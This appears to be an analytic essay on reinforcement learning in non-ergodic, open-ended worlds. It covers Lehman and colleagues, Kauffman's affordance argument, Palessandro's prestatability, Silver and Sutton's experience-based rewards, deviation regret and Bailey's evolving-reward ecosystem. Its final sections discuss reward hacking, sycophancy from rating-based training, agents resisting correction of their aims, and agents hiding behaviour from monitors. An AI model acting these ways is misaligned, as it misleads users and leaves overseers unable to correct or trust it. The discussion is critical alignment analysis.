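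O'Donnell's *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016) uses a simple model of ergodicity that lacks many of the properties Davidson's approach attributes to ergodicity. The dispute is partly about vocabulary. Davidson and North could give up the word "ergodic" and still be right that earlier data contain no sign of some later changes.

### How the usual formalism hides surprises

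Lehman and colleagues blame much of reinforcement learning's fragility on its standard mathematics, which they criticize mainly for leaving out the passage of time.

Most versions of reinforcement learning assume that an agent will operate in the same world it trained in, and that this world won't change. Researchers often vary the training environment to make the agent more robust, but they have to decide what to vary. Discounting also makes the agent give little weight to the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so even a disaster at that distance hardly affects the agent's choice. Average-reward learning avoids discounting, but Lehman and colleagues note that its theory often assumes the agent can recover from any mistake.

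Episodes also end before some consequences appear. A robot might finish a task slightly faster by wearing out its motors, which does little harm within one episode but a great deal over the robot's life. The training data usually lack dates, and many algorithms mix recent experience with much older experience, so the agent cannot tell which mistakes it made early on and how it later learned to avoid them.

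A designer who already knows about motor wear can lengthen the episodes or penalize the robot for wear. Simplifications such as short episodes do the most damage when nobody knows what problems they hide. Researchers have relaxed many of these simplifications, but Lehman and colleagues argue that the designer still has to foresee most of the problems.

| Extension | What it adds | What the designer must still supply |
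|---|---|---|
| Bounded-parameter decision processes | Transition probabilities and rewards that are known only roughly | The ranges they can take |
| Robust reinforcement learning | Training against noise and changes in the world | The kinds and sizes of change |
| Meta-learning | Practice on many tasks, so that the agent adapts faster to the next one | The collection of tasks |
| Open-world recognition | A warning that an input is unfamiliar | What to do after the warning |

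Meta-learning aims to teach agents how to learn, but it may not solve the problem. If the test tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks, an agent's best strategy is to recognize which task it faces and apply a stored solution. It can do this perfectly without being able to learn anything of a new kind.

Heavy training may even make matters worse. Lehman and colleagues think an agent trained heavily in a closed world has an incentive to treat that world's simplifications as facts. They compare such an agent to lenders before the 2007 mortgage crisis, who assumed that large numbers of risky borrowers would not default together. The comparison is suggestive, but they don't test the idea on trained agents.

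A reward model trained on a fixed set of examples may also not recognise an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind. Lehman and colleagues propose testing this by giving reward models strange but objectively correct solutions and checking the scores. A written rubric has the same problem if it describes one good method and the agent finds another. Designers therefore have to foresee some of the good outcomes as well as the bad ones.

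### Diversify and filter

Lehman and colleagues call the dominant approach "anticipate and train". Designers collect as many situations as they can, add variations they expect, train one policy on all of them and hope that it generalises. Lehman and colleagues call evolution's approach "diversify and filter". Evolution keeps producing different organisms, and whatever happens next removes those that cannot cope, so nobody has to predict what will happen.

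According to Lehman and colleagues, this works because several conditions hold together. Organisms can vary in almost any respect, including how they learn. Their lineages stay diverse, and each one creates new problems for the others. Survival over an indefinite period then determines which lineages persist. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, thrived in the North American Great Lakes, where their ancestors had never lived.

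The advantage belongs to the population. Suppose each of 20 lineages independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving some disaster. The chance that at least one survives is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent, but any particular lineage will probably die out. A company might accept such losses among 20 copies of a program in a simulator, but hardly among 20 surgical robots, whose failures could harm patients.

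Evolution's record also looks better than it is because we notice the survivors. Zebra mussels became famous because they spread, while species that died in the ballast tank went unnoticed. A long record of success also doesn't guarantee that a group will survive the next surprise. Lehman and colleagues note that trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and then died out.

One suggestion for machines is to train many policies that all handle ordinary tasks, but in different ways, then discard those that fail on unusual ones. However, someone has to write the unusual tasks or ask a language model to write them. Lehman and colleagues admit that training directly on such imagined scenarios would still involve anticipating what might happen. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has used simulated evolution to tackle unknown unknowns directly. Their explanation of why organisms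 are robust is plausible, but it has not yet led to a machine that is robust in the same way.

### A driving test in London

Lehman and colleagues illustrated the weakness of current methods with a self-driving policy trained only in the United States and then moved to Britain without further training. In January 2025 they called this "exceedingly ambitious", although human drivers manage it.

London's first robotaxi service, which opened on 3 September 2026, doesn't settle whether designers can foresee what an open world will produce. Its cars use software from Wayve, a British company that has been testing in London since 2018 (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). They also have a supervisor behind the wheel. An operator briefly took over at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration two days before the launch (The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch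 London’s first robotaxi service*).

The presence of a supervisor in London's first robotaxi is weak evidence about what the software can do. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver. Britain created a separate permit for driverless taxis in May, but no company had used it by early September.

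Waymo, an American company, comes closer to the example. It told reporters it intended to carry passengers in London without a driver by the end of 2026, if the government allowed it. Its cars had driven 173 million miles on their own, mostly in the United States, according to the Greek site Newsbeast's *Ταξί χωρίς οδηγό αναμένεται να κυκλοφορήσουν στο Ηνωμένο Βασίλειο τον Σεπτέμβριο*, which relays a BBC report. But safety drivers first took the cars around London to map its roads. A successful launch would therefore show how well an American system works after local preparation. No company has a good reason to skip that preparation, so a test without it may never take place on public roads.

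Wayve (2026) advertises a "Global Road Trip" to test how its software drives in other countries, and plans to launch in Tokyo. The Tokyo launch would be informative if Wayve published how the software drove there before being trained on any Japanese data.

Driving on the left in Britain is a well-known difference, so a failure there would in any case be weak evidence about unknown unknowns. A designer can list that difference in advance, along with roundabouts and different road signs, and human drivers know about it before they leave the airport. Lehman and colleagues give a better example when they point out that one surprise can affect many copies of a policy at once. If hundreds of cars run the same software, one unusual event can stop them all, much as a power cut in San Francisco stopped a number of Waymo's cars.

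### Whether anyone can list the uses of a thing

The stronger claim begins with affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to a particular agent. A low wall is a seat for an adult and a barrier for a toddler. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, build an argument on this idea that runs roughly as follows:

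1. General intelligence includes being able to notice new affordances and use them.
2. An affordance depends on the agent's goals, abilities and surroundings as well as on the object.
3. Nobody can write a complete list of an object's uses in advance.
4. Affordances therefore cannot be handled by an algorithm, meaning a procedure that a universal Turing machine could carry out. (A universal Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.)
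5. AI agents are algorithms, so they cannot have general intelligence.

The third step is Kauffman's point about the engine block, which he and Roli had defended in *The world is not a theorem* (2021). A program can list the whole numbers because they have an order and a rule leads from each one to the next, but the uses of a screwdriver, such as opening a tin of paint or wedging a door, have no such order. Kauffman and Roli conclude in *Biology, not physics, holds the key to reality* that no mathematical framework can capture how organisms repurpose their worlds, even in principle.

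Roli and colleagues also use a riddle whose digits look like terms in an algebra problem. The simple solution is to count the closed loops in each digit, so an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. They think that solving such problems requires a change of viewpoint that algorithms can't make. A program that compared the digits' shapes as well as their values could solve this riddle easily, but Roli and colleagues would presumably answer that somebody first had to think of including the shapes.

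*Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* accepts the idea of affordances but argues that Kauffman and Roli overemphasise non-ergodicity, given that people's uses of things also recur and stay stable over time. People mostly use chairs for sitting, year after year. A designer can therefore foresee most of what an agent will meet, even if the list is never complete. This is less reassuring where a single unforeseen case can do permanent harm.

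In *Artificial intelligence* (July 2026), Roli, Succi and Kauffman applied the argument to current language models. They distinguish unpredictable systems, where nobody knows which possibility will occur, from "unprestatable" ones, where nobody can state the possibilities beforehand. They consider evolution and some human art unprestatable, but AI systems only unpredictable to some extent.

In one sense, a language model's possible outputs are known in advance. If it chooses from 100,000 word fragments, it can produce $10^{5000}$ sequences of 1,000 fragments, and a simple program could list them all given enough time. But the same list includes every short poem, patent and scientific abstract that a person could write with those fragments, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks a kind of novelty that human writers have. One could argue that novelty lies in what a text means or does, which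 the list leaves out, but that applies equally to texts from a machine.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that write their own tools. Such an agent could in theory change the range of things it can do, but the paper suggests that the language model writing the tools can only fill gaps in what already exists, because it is a probabilistic model of human language. That doesn't follow, because a model of this type normally gives some probability to every sequence, including those that nobody has written. Its training makes some ideas unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Designers may not foresee these ideas. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) notes that programmers usually don't know what their generative systems will produce.

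### Listing the possibilities and knowing which will matter

In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, the physicist Palessandro (2026) makes Kauffman's idea precise enough to prove something about it. He assumes that a system has a fixed set of detailed states, and treats a description of the system as a way of grouping those states. Describing air by its temperature, for example, groups together all arrangements of its molecules that have the same temperature. He asks whether we can state in advance the variables we will need to describe the system later.

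He separates two versions of this question. A system is formally prestatable if some rule generates a vocabulary of variables from which we can build every description the problem allows. It is dynamically prestatable if a procedure can also decide whether each variable in that vocabulary will ever become relevant.

A finite system that follows fixed, known rules always passes both tests. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and 20 states in about 52 trillion, but the number is always finite. The system must also repeat itself eventually, so in principle one could watch until it did and note every variable that mattered. Palessandro adds that this may be hopeless in practice.

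Infinite systems can fail. His example has states that are endless sequences of zeros and ones, $(g_0,g_1,g_2,\ldots)$. An observer sees only $g_0$ and wants to predict its next few values. At each step, the system picks a hidden position and copies its value into $g_0$:

$$g_0 \leftarrow g_{\sigma(t)},$$

where $\sigma(t)$ is the position picked at step $t$. If the next three picks are 2, 5 and 2, the observer needs to know $g_0$, $g_2$ and $g_5$ and can ignore everything else. The vocabulary is complete from the start, since it consists of all the positions.

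In one version, the system picks positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, so every variable will matter at some point. In another, the system works through a numbered list of all computer programs, running a little of each in turn. It picks position $n$ only when it finds that program $n$, run on its own number, has stopped. Otherwise it sets $g_0$ to zero. The variable $g_n$ will then matter at some point if and only if program $n$ stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide this for every program, so no procedure can decide which variables will ever matter.

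The observer knows the laws, has a complete vocabulary and can calculate what happens at any given step, but still cannot tell in general whether a variable will ever be needed. This result limits a designer less than it first appears to. If an agent will run for a million steps, its designer only needs to know what will matter within those steps, and for this system could find out by calculating them all.

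The example also complicates the contrast between programs and living things. The second version is itself a program, although one with unlimited memory, and it is dynamically unprestatable by Palessandro's definition. If we insist that real computers are finite, the obstacle disappears for them, but also for any organism in a finite world with fixed, known rules. Kauffman would deny that a fixed set of detailed states is enough to describe the biosphere, but that disagreement is about physics and biology, and the mathematics of computers doesn't resolve it.

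### Finding a new use without a complete list

The weakest step in the affordance argument is from "nobody can list all the uses" to "no algorithm can find a new one", because finding one more item doesn't require a method for finding them all. Arithmetic provides a counterexample to this type of reasoning. Kurt Gödel's work implies that no program can list all the true statements of arithmetic without including false ones, but programs can still prove theorems that nobody had proved before.

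To find a new use for something, a program needs a way to generate candidates and a way to test them. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which molecules stop bacteria from growing, then used it to search a library of existing drugs and drug candidates. The network identified a compound previously studied as a diabetes treatment, and laboratory tests confirmed that the compound kills bacteria. This use of the compound was new, but the researchers had already specified the kind of use they wanted, so the network only had to find a molecule that fitted it.

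In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues had simulated agents play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or seeking successfully. Some seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this, but an ordinary learning algorithm found it.

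A defender of the affordance argument can reply that the simulator already allowed every position of every box. That is true, but physics also allows every position of a screwdriver, so by this standard people who open paint tins with screwdrivers have discovered nothing new either. If what counts is discovering a function, the seekers discovered one.

The argument seems stronger when it concerns goals. The seekers found a new way to reach a goal that their designers had chosen. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman trace an organism's goals to its need to keep itself alive, and they doubt that an algorithm could want anything in this way. Even if they are right, an agent can still surprise its designers by how it pursues a goal they gave it, which is enough to cause problems for criteria written in advance.

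More recent results are harder to interpret. Lehman and colleagues cite the ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to require skills that rarely appear in training data. They said language models had done poorly on it until recently. In 2024, Chollet reported a breakthrough high score for o3, an OpenAI model. This is evidence against the view that such models can only repeat what they have seen. But the puzzle format had been public since 2019, so developers had had years to prepare for it. We can't tell from the score how much of the improvement comes from handling novelty better and how much from the puzzles becoming less novel.

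### Complex systems and adequate models

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend another version of the strong claim. They argue that building a machine with human-level intelligence would require a mathematical model of the human mind and its interactions with the world. The mind and the world are both complex systems, which change their own rules, depend heavily on context and react to tiny differences. Landgrebe and Smith include non-ergodicity among the properties of such systems. They say a learning algorithm needs examples representative of what will come later, and a non-ergodic process doesn't supply them. They conclude that nobody can model these systems well enough to build the machine.

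Their point about examples is sound when the process really does stop resembling its past. But their argument needs much more, because it has to rule out models that are good enough for a given purpose. William Rapaport objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary or even unhelpful. The economist Herbert Simon had made a related point decades earlier, when he argued that people rarely find the best option in a complicated world and so look for a satisfactory one, which he called "satisficing".

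Weather forecasts, for example, are useful even though the atmosphere is chaotic and no model predicts it perfectly or for very long. A farmer can use tomorrow's forecast to decide whether to harvest today, and forecasters can measure how quickly their accuracy falls as they look further ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, one of their examples of a complex system. Language models have since cast serious doubt on that prediction. Lehman and colleagues, who are also critical of these models, think that very broad training data seems to capture much of language-based behaviour through a form of interpolation, but they still expect the models to be fragile in qualitatively new situations. This suggests that non-ergodicity limits how long and how widely a model remains adequate, but does not rule out adequate models altogether.

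How good a model has to be depends on how much harm its errors can do. A translation program that fails on one sentence in a thousand is useful. An agent that can take a fatal step may need a much lower failure rate, and surprises too rare to affect its average performance could still be reason enough not to use it.

### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

An outcome is unforeseen if the designers did not think of it, but unforeseeable only if they could not have thought of it given what anyone knew at the time. People often say that nobody could have foreseen a failure when nobody had listed it. Only an unforeseeable failure supports the conclusion that writing better criteria would not have helped.

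*Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* describes a way to reduce the number of unforeseen outcomes. An assessor makes a small change to a known possibility, then varies the result again, so no step requires a large leap of imagination. For a delivery robot, the assessor might start with a pedestrian blocking its path, then consider two robots blocking each other, and then a row of stranded robots blocking an ambulance.

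But the list soon becomes unmanageable. If each possibility has five variations, the fifth round alone produces 3,125 possibilities. The ambulance is on the list, along with thousands of events that will never happen. In practice, a designer may find it harder to know which possibilities deserve attention than to name them. This resembles Palessandro's distinction between having the vocabulary and knowing which parts of it will matter.

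Designers can also estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams list hazards independently. Suppose one team finds 40 and the other 50, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it found about half of all findable hazards, the total is around 100. Together the teams listed 70, which leaves about 30. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. The estimate is probably too low, because some hazards are obvious to everyone, and it doesn't include hazards that neither team could have found.

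Whether an outcome was foreseeable also depends on how precisely we describe it. Nobody designing the medical agent could have named a food additive that did not exist yet. But doctors know that drugs can interact with food, so a designer could have foreseen that some future ingredient might be harmful with some drug. A criterion this general might require the agent to check for new reports of harm before prescribing.

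Some outcomes have causes that designers cannot describe in advance, even broadly. A mine safety inspector in 1890 could not have listed radiation as a danger, because nobody knew of radioactivity until 1896. The inspector could still have counted how many miners fell ill.

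## Rewards taken from the consequences of actions

The inspector of 1890 could have noticed the harm by counting sick miners, even without knowing its cause. Some researchers want AI agents to learn similarly, from the consequences of their actions. The main statement of this view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect systems that imitate people to run out of useful human data, and want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience instead.

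One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. Trial and error suits mathematics well because the rules of proof don't change and a failed proof harms nobody. Silver and Sutton want to extend the method to health, education and science, where conditions change and failures can harm people.

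### What a judge cannot reward

Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for an expert's verdict on an action whose effects nobody has seen yet. A rubric is a written form of prejudgement. They argue that relying on prejudgement usually limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its judge undervalues.

Suppose a judge reads two cake recipes and gives the ordinary one 7 out of 10 and a strange one 4. People who eat the cakes give the ordinary one 7 and the strange one 9. An agent trained on the judge's scores will learn to avoid the strange recipe, and more training will make it better at avoiding recipes of that kind. An agent trained on the eaters' scores would learn to choose the strange recipe, which makes the better cake.

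A grounded reward can come from a person, provided that person reports an effect of the action. Silver and Sutton give the examples of users reporting how tired they feel after exercise or how much a headache hurts. Other signals come from instruments and records. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor could use exam results; and an agent looking for a stronger material could use its measured strength.

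The ceiling is probably higher than Silver and Sutton suggest, because people can often recognise good work, such as a good tune, that they could not have produced. An expert's judgement may also draw on many past consequences. A baker can reject a recipe containing a poisonous leaf without tasting the cake, because other people have already found out what the leaf does.

Silver and Sutton would reply that expert opinion can be wrong for centuries. They imagine an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. People had to run experiments and revise their principles to get beyond each era's way of thinking. This is a good reason to check judges against outcomes, but it does not justify an agent ignoring the judges when an experiment could kill someone.

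### Letting users adjust the reward

A general-purpose assistant can't serve everyone by maximising one measurement. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward function that selects and combines measured signals to suit the user's goal, and that changes in response to the user's feedback. In the simplest version, the reward at step $t$ is a weighted sum,

$$r_t=\sum_i \theta_i\, m_{i,t},$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the value of signal $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. At the lower level, the agent learns a policy that maximises this reward. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied with the results.

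For example, suppose a user asks for help getting fitter, and the reward gives one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A plan with 15,000 steps and six hours of sleep scores 21, while a gentler plan with 9,000 steps and eight hours scores 17. The agent promotes the first plan, and the user complains of exhaustion. If the system then raises the reward for sleep to four points an hour, the plans score 39 and 41, and the agent switches to the gentler one. A single complaint has changed what the agent will pursue over many days of practice, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

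They suggest using a neural network for the reward function, with the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as its input. This is more flexible than a list of weights, since the network could respond to patterns nobody had named. It is still limited to what the agent can observe. If no sensor registers the pain in the user's knee, the network has no information about it until the user mentions it.

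*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, agrees that agents need signals from real events, but objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how the two levels would work, including which observations should become rewards and which signal should take priority when two conflict. The reply also points out that a single number discards information. A failed software test shows that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain which cases are affected. An agent could observe all three under Silver and Sutton's proposal, so the criticism applies mainly to a learner that uses only the number.

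### A world larger than the agent

Sutton also has a more general reason for wanting agents to keep learning, which he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, Sutton says the world is obviously far more complex than any agent in it, because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

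A delivery robot might work in a city of a thousand streets but have only enough memory for detailed notes on ten. If its notes never change, the best it can do is cover the ten streets it uses most. If it can rewrite them as it travels, it can always have notes on the streets nearby. This helps even if the city never changes. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a stationary world will seem to change unpredictably to an agent too small to represent it.

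Building a larger agent may not solve this problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment. Researchers have often modelled the problem by limiting the agent's capacity by hand, which makes the limit look removable.

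Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against relying on simulators and synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". When their interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep finding and correcting the differences between the simulator and the road. He would rather have the agent learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. That would save the engineers a lot of work, but the agent may discover an error in its model by having an accident on the road, where, unlike in a simulator, people can be hurt.

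The big world hypothesis is weaker than Kauffman's claim that nobody can list what the world will produce, because a world whose possibilities could all be listed could still be far too big for any agent to store. The hypothesis also applies more to policies than to rewards. A chess player, for example, can keep improving for decades while the aim remains checkmate. Rewards need to change only if they are rough approximations, as a formula for "fitness" or "a good education" surely is.

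### Measuring an agent that never stops learning

Elelimy and colleagues think that reinforcement learning's standard methods are unsuited to such agents. Researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process, look for a policy that can stay fixed once found, score it by its expected total reward, and test it in episodes. These practices support one another. For example, searching for the best fixed policy makes sense only in a world that has one, and episodic tests, which reset the world, provide such worlds.

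Elelimy and colleagues also reject the usual ergodicity assumptions for the real world, mainly because an agent cannot return to earlier states. Taken literally, this makes every environment irreversible in the same way, which is too broad to be very useful. A delivery robot never returns to exactly the same world, but it can return to its depot with a full battery, and for most purposes that is enough. The important distinction is whether a change leaves the robot able to work.

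In their alternative, the environment is any rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the entire history and the agent's latest action. States need not recur, and no average has to settle. They then compare the agent with a modified version of itself, placed in the situations the agent actually reached. They call the modification a deviation. It might change what the agent does in one kind of situation, or replace its policy altogether. The deviation regret is

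$$\rho_T(\phi)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid \phi(\sigma),h_{t-1}]-\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid \sigma,h_{t-1}]\Big).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far, $\sigma$ is the agent's learning rule, and $\phi(\sigma)$ is the same rule with deviation $\phi$ applied to every policy it produces. $G_t$ is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. An agent does well if this quantity approaches zero or less for every deviation considered.

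Elelimy and colleagues illustrate deviation regret with two states. Staying put earns 2 points a step in the better state and 1 in the worse, and switching states earns −10. With a discount factor of one half, staying forever is worth 4 in the better state and 2 in the worse. For an agent that has moved to the worse state, switching back and then staying is worth −8, so it should stay where it is. An ordinary comparison with the best possible run would still count the earlier move against the agent, while deviation regret evaluates only what it does from its current state. Switching back becomes worthwhile if the discount factor is above 11/12, so the right action depends on how much weight the evaluation gives to future rewards.

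They also removed the resets from Swimmer, a standard task with a simulated swimming robot, and trained ten agents on it with PPO. All ten learned at first, but by 20 million steps all had failed. The researchers then tested copies of each agent's network saved earlier in training. The best copy would almost always have earned more than the agent did from the same points in the run. The networks were therefore large enough to represent a better policy, but the agents had failed to keep it. The average reward would have shown the decline, but not that a better policy was available to the agent.

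Deviation regret is less suitable where mistakes are permanent. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a step until it destroys itself at step 1,000, and the evaluator looks 100 steps ahead without discounting. A deviation that avoided the accident would have earned 1 extra point as judged from step 901, 2 from step 902, and so on up to 100 from step 1,000, for a total regret of 5,050. After the accident no deviation helps, so regret stops accumulating. Over a million steps the average regret is about 0.005 a step, although the robot has lost nearly 1 point a step. Elelimy and colleagues say that an agent is doing the best it can if no deviation would help from where it is. Plaut and colleagues object to this kind of forgiving standard.

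Estimating deviation regret from a single run is also risky. The proof that the estimate becomes accurate assumes the agent takes every available action with at least some fixed positive probability at every step. If a fatal action is always available, the agent will eventually take it, like the robot that has to keep entering the crowd.

The rule for calculating rewards stays fixed throughout, so although Elelimy and colleagues' agent never stops learning, it always learns to pursue the same thing.

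### Rewards that evolve inside a simulation

Bailey let the rewards change as well. He simulated an ecosystem of creatures called Ents, which eat plants, reproduce and die after at most about 200 seconds. They all share one policy, which PPO keeps updating from their combined experience. An Ent is rewarded for eating, having offspring and gaining any of four "currencies", including coins, and is penalized for pain. Each reward and penalty has its own weight. Bailey chose the starting weights by trial and error, including 1 for an offspring and 0.3 for a coin.

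An Ent inherits its weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother itself, it compares what it has collected with that expectation and passes on a revised weight:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i+\beta_i\,\operatorname{sign}\big(A_i-E_i(\tau)\big).$$

$A_i$ is the reward of type $i$ collected so far, $E_i(\tau)$ is the amount expected by age $\tau$, and $\beta_i$ is a fixed increment. If a mother has collected more coins than expected, her offspring value coins slightly more, and the expectation moves in the same direction.

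This rule alone doesn't favour good behaviour, because it reinforces whatever the mother did more of than expected, even if that was harmful. Reproduction corrects this, because Ents that waste their lives on coins have fewer offspring to inherit their tastes.

Bailey tested this by adding coins that have no use and take time to collect, leaving less time for eating and reproducing. In preliminary tests with a fixed policy, up to 30 new coins every ten seconds did not affect populations, but populations always died out at 50 or more. In the main experiment, he started at 10 coins and increased the supply past 100 at one of two speeds.

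| What could change | Survived the slower increase | Survived the faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The policy and the rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| The policy, the rewards and inherited bodily traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards only delayed the collapse, from an average of about 6,200 seconds to about 10,000 under the slower increase. The Ents kept learning to pursue rewards that no longer helped them survive. In the surviving populations whose rewards could change, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to around 0.03, and the Ents left many coins on the ground. When their bodies could evolve too, the populations died out under the faster increase. Bailey suggests that harmful genetic variation reduced those populations before the rewards had time to adapt.

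Bailey then gave the coins direct effects. When they acted as vitamins, which supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs. When they acted as a weak poison and the supply grew slowly, nine of 12 populations learned to avoid them in time. When the poison was strong and the supply grew quickly, all 12 populations died. He attributes the deaths to the speed, but his table shows that the poison was also stronger, so these runs can't separate the two effects.

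In a final experiment, the Ents had never seen coins or vitamins, and the weight on collecting them started near zero. It stayed there when useless coins appeared but rose to the maximum when vitamins did. However, the reward function already included a component for collecting these objects, and Bailey acknowledges that his method can only adjust existing components. He suggests that agents might add new ones when something surprises them, but doesn't say how.

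The simulation shows that a population can change its own rewards and survive a challenge that it would not survive with fixed rewards. It is much weaker evidence about a single agent, because thousands of Ents lived and died before later ones had better rewards, much like the lineages in evolution's "diversify and filter". Bailey also restarted the world whenever the whole population died during the initial training.

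Survival is a convenient measure of success for an ecosystem, but the designer of a health assistant wants to improve users' health. If assistants that kept their users subscribed produced more successors, the same process could produce later versions that prioritize subscriptions over health. Bailey looked for signs that the Ents were raising their own weights just to earn more reward. He found none under stable conditions, though he warns that a more complex environment might give them more opportunities to do so.

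### Whether the agent will share its users' aims

A user who asks for help getting fit wants more than a good reading on a fitness tracker. Every signal that Silver and Sutton suggest can improve without the user getting what they wanted.

| Goal | Measured signal | How it could improve for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better fitness | Steps, sleep and heart rate | The agent pressures the user into exhausting exercise |
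| Learning Spanish | Exam results | The agent drills old exam papers |
| A stronger material | Strength in a simulator | The agent exploits an error in the simulator |
| A better cake | The user's rating | The agent persuades the user that the cake is good |

One safety researcher who works on this kind of agent argues that adjusting the reward won't solve the problem. A powerful agent might find an extreme strategy that scores well on any combination of measurements, and letting users choose among the combinations doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. A penalty for visible distress could teach the agent to stop users from showing it. An agent can also earn approval by flattery, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it added users' ratings to the training signal for an update to GPT-4o.

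His objection goes beyond badly chosen rewards. An agent picks its plans using learned estimates of which ones are good, and these can be wrong about plans it has never tried. He compares the agent to a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would feel rewarding, but taking it conflicts with the person's current values, and some people even take medicine to block its effects. We usually admire that choice, but a designer would worry about an agent that protected its current aims from correction in the same way. Designers can now fix such problems as they find them, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its plans.

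He thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found it. His claim that every combination of signals is dangerous rests on examples and general reasoning, and it is much more persuasive for a very capable agent with many ways to act. An assistant that can only recommend gyms and podcasts has few ways to force anyone to exercise. But Silver and Sutton want agents that run code, control laboratory equipment and pursue goals for years, and they acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene with such agents.

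Silver and Sutton think that learning from experience would also make agents safer in some ways. An agent could notice that its behaviour was causing concern or distress, and change it. People could also correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their version of a thought experiment about an agent told to make paperclips, the reward would be modified when people became worried, before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

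However, noticing distress doesn't give an agent a reason to prevent it. A salesman may see that a customer is uncomfortable and press harder. The agent will change course only if distress lowers its reward or if it has learned to care about distress in some other way, and the designers have to arrange this beforehand. *Experience Is More Than Reward* adds that the same awareness could help an agent detect when people are monitoring it and hide behavior they would reject. Silver and Sutton's answer is strongest for mistakes that people can see and undo.

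### Learning from outcomes in time

Some companies already update their models from what happens after release. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed cites Cursor, which makes software for programmers. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users of Tab, its autocomplete model, and then makes one update from the whole batch. He thinks its Composer model also learns from use.

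Autocomplete suits this method because users respond quickly and a bad suggestion usually wastes only a moment of their time. Someone still has to decide in advance what counts as a good outcome. Suppose the model gained 0.75 points when a user accepted a suggestion and lost 0.25 when the user rejected it. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion would earn an average of $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$ points, so the model should stay silent when $p$ is below 0.25. Those two numbers would determine how often the model interrupted people, but the reward would not depend on whether the accepted code still worked a month later.

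Javed wants to go further and have his own copy of a model learn from him alone, so that his teaching doesn't compete with what 100,000 other people want to teach it. This is still unsolved. A network that learns heavily from one new example tends to damage what it knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes this can be fixed, partly by giving every connection in the network its own learning speed, so that most of them hardly change.

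Even if he is right, a single stream of experience contains less evidence than a large batch. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover with one treatment and 50 per cent with another. If an agent tries each treatment once, the better one will appear better 30 per cent of the time, worse 20 per cent of the time, and no different the other 50 per cent. An expert who has read a trial with thousands of patients can give much better advice without waiting for this patient's result. For rare or fatal outcomes, the expert's prejudgement may be the only useful information available before the agent acts.

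Delay makes the problem worse. If a health assistant gives the same new advice to another 10,000 people each day, and the harm takes 90 days to appear, 900,000 people will have received the advice before the first bad result appears. Silver and Sutton suggest that the time needed for real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, could naturally slow AI's self-improvement. That delay would protect patients only if developers waited for the results before giving the advice to everyone. Faster signals such as heart rate can shorten the wait, but someone first has to show that they predict the illness that matters.

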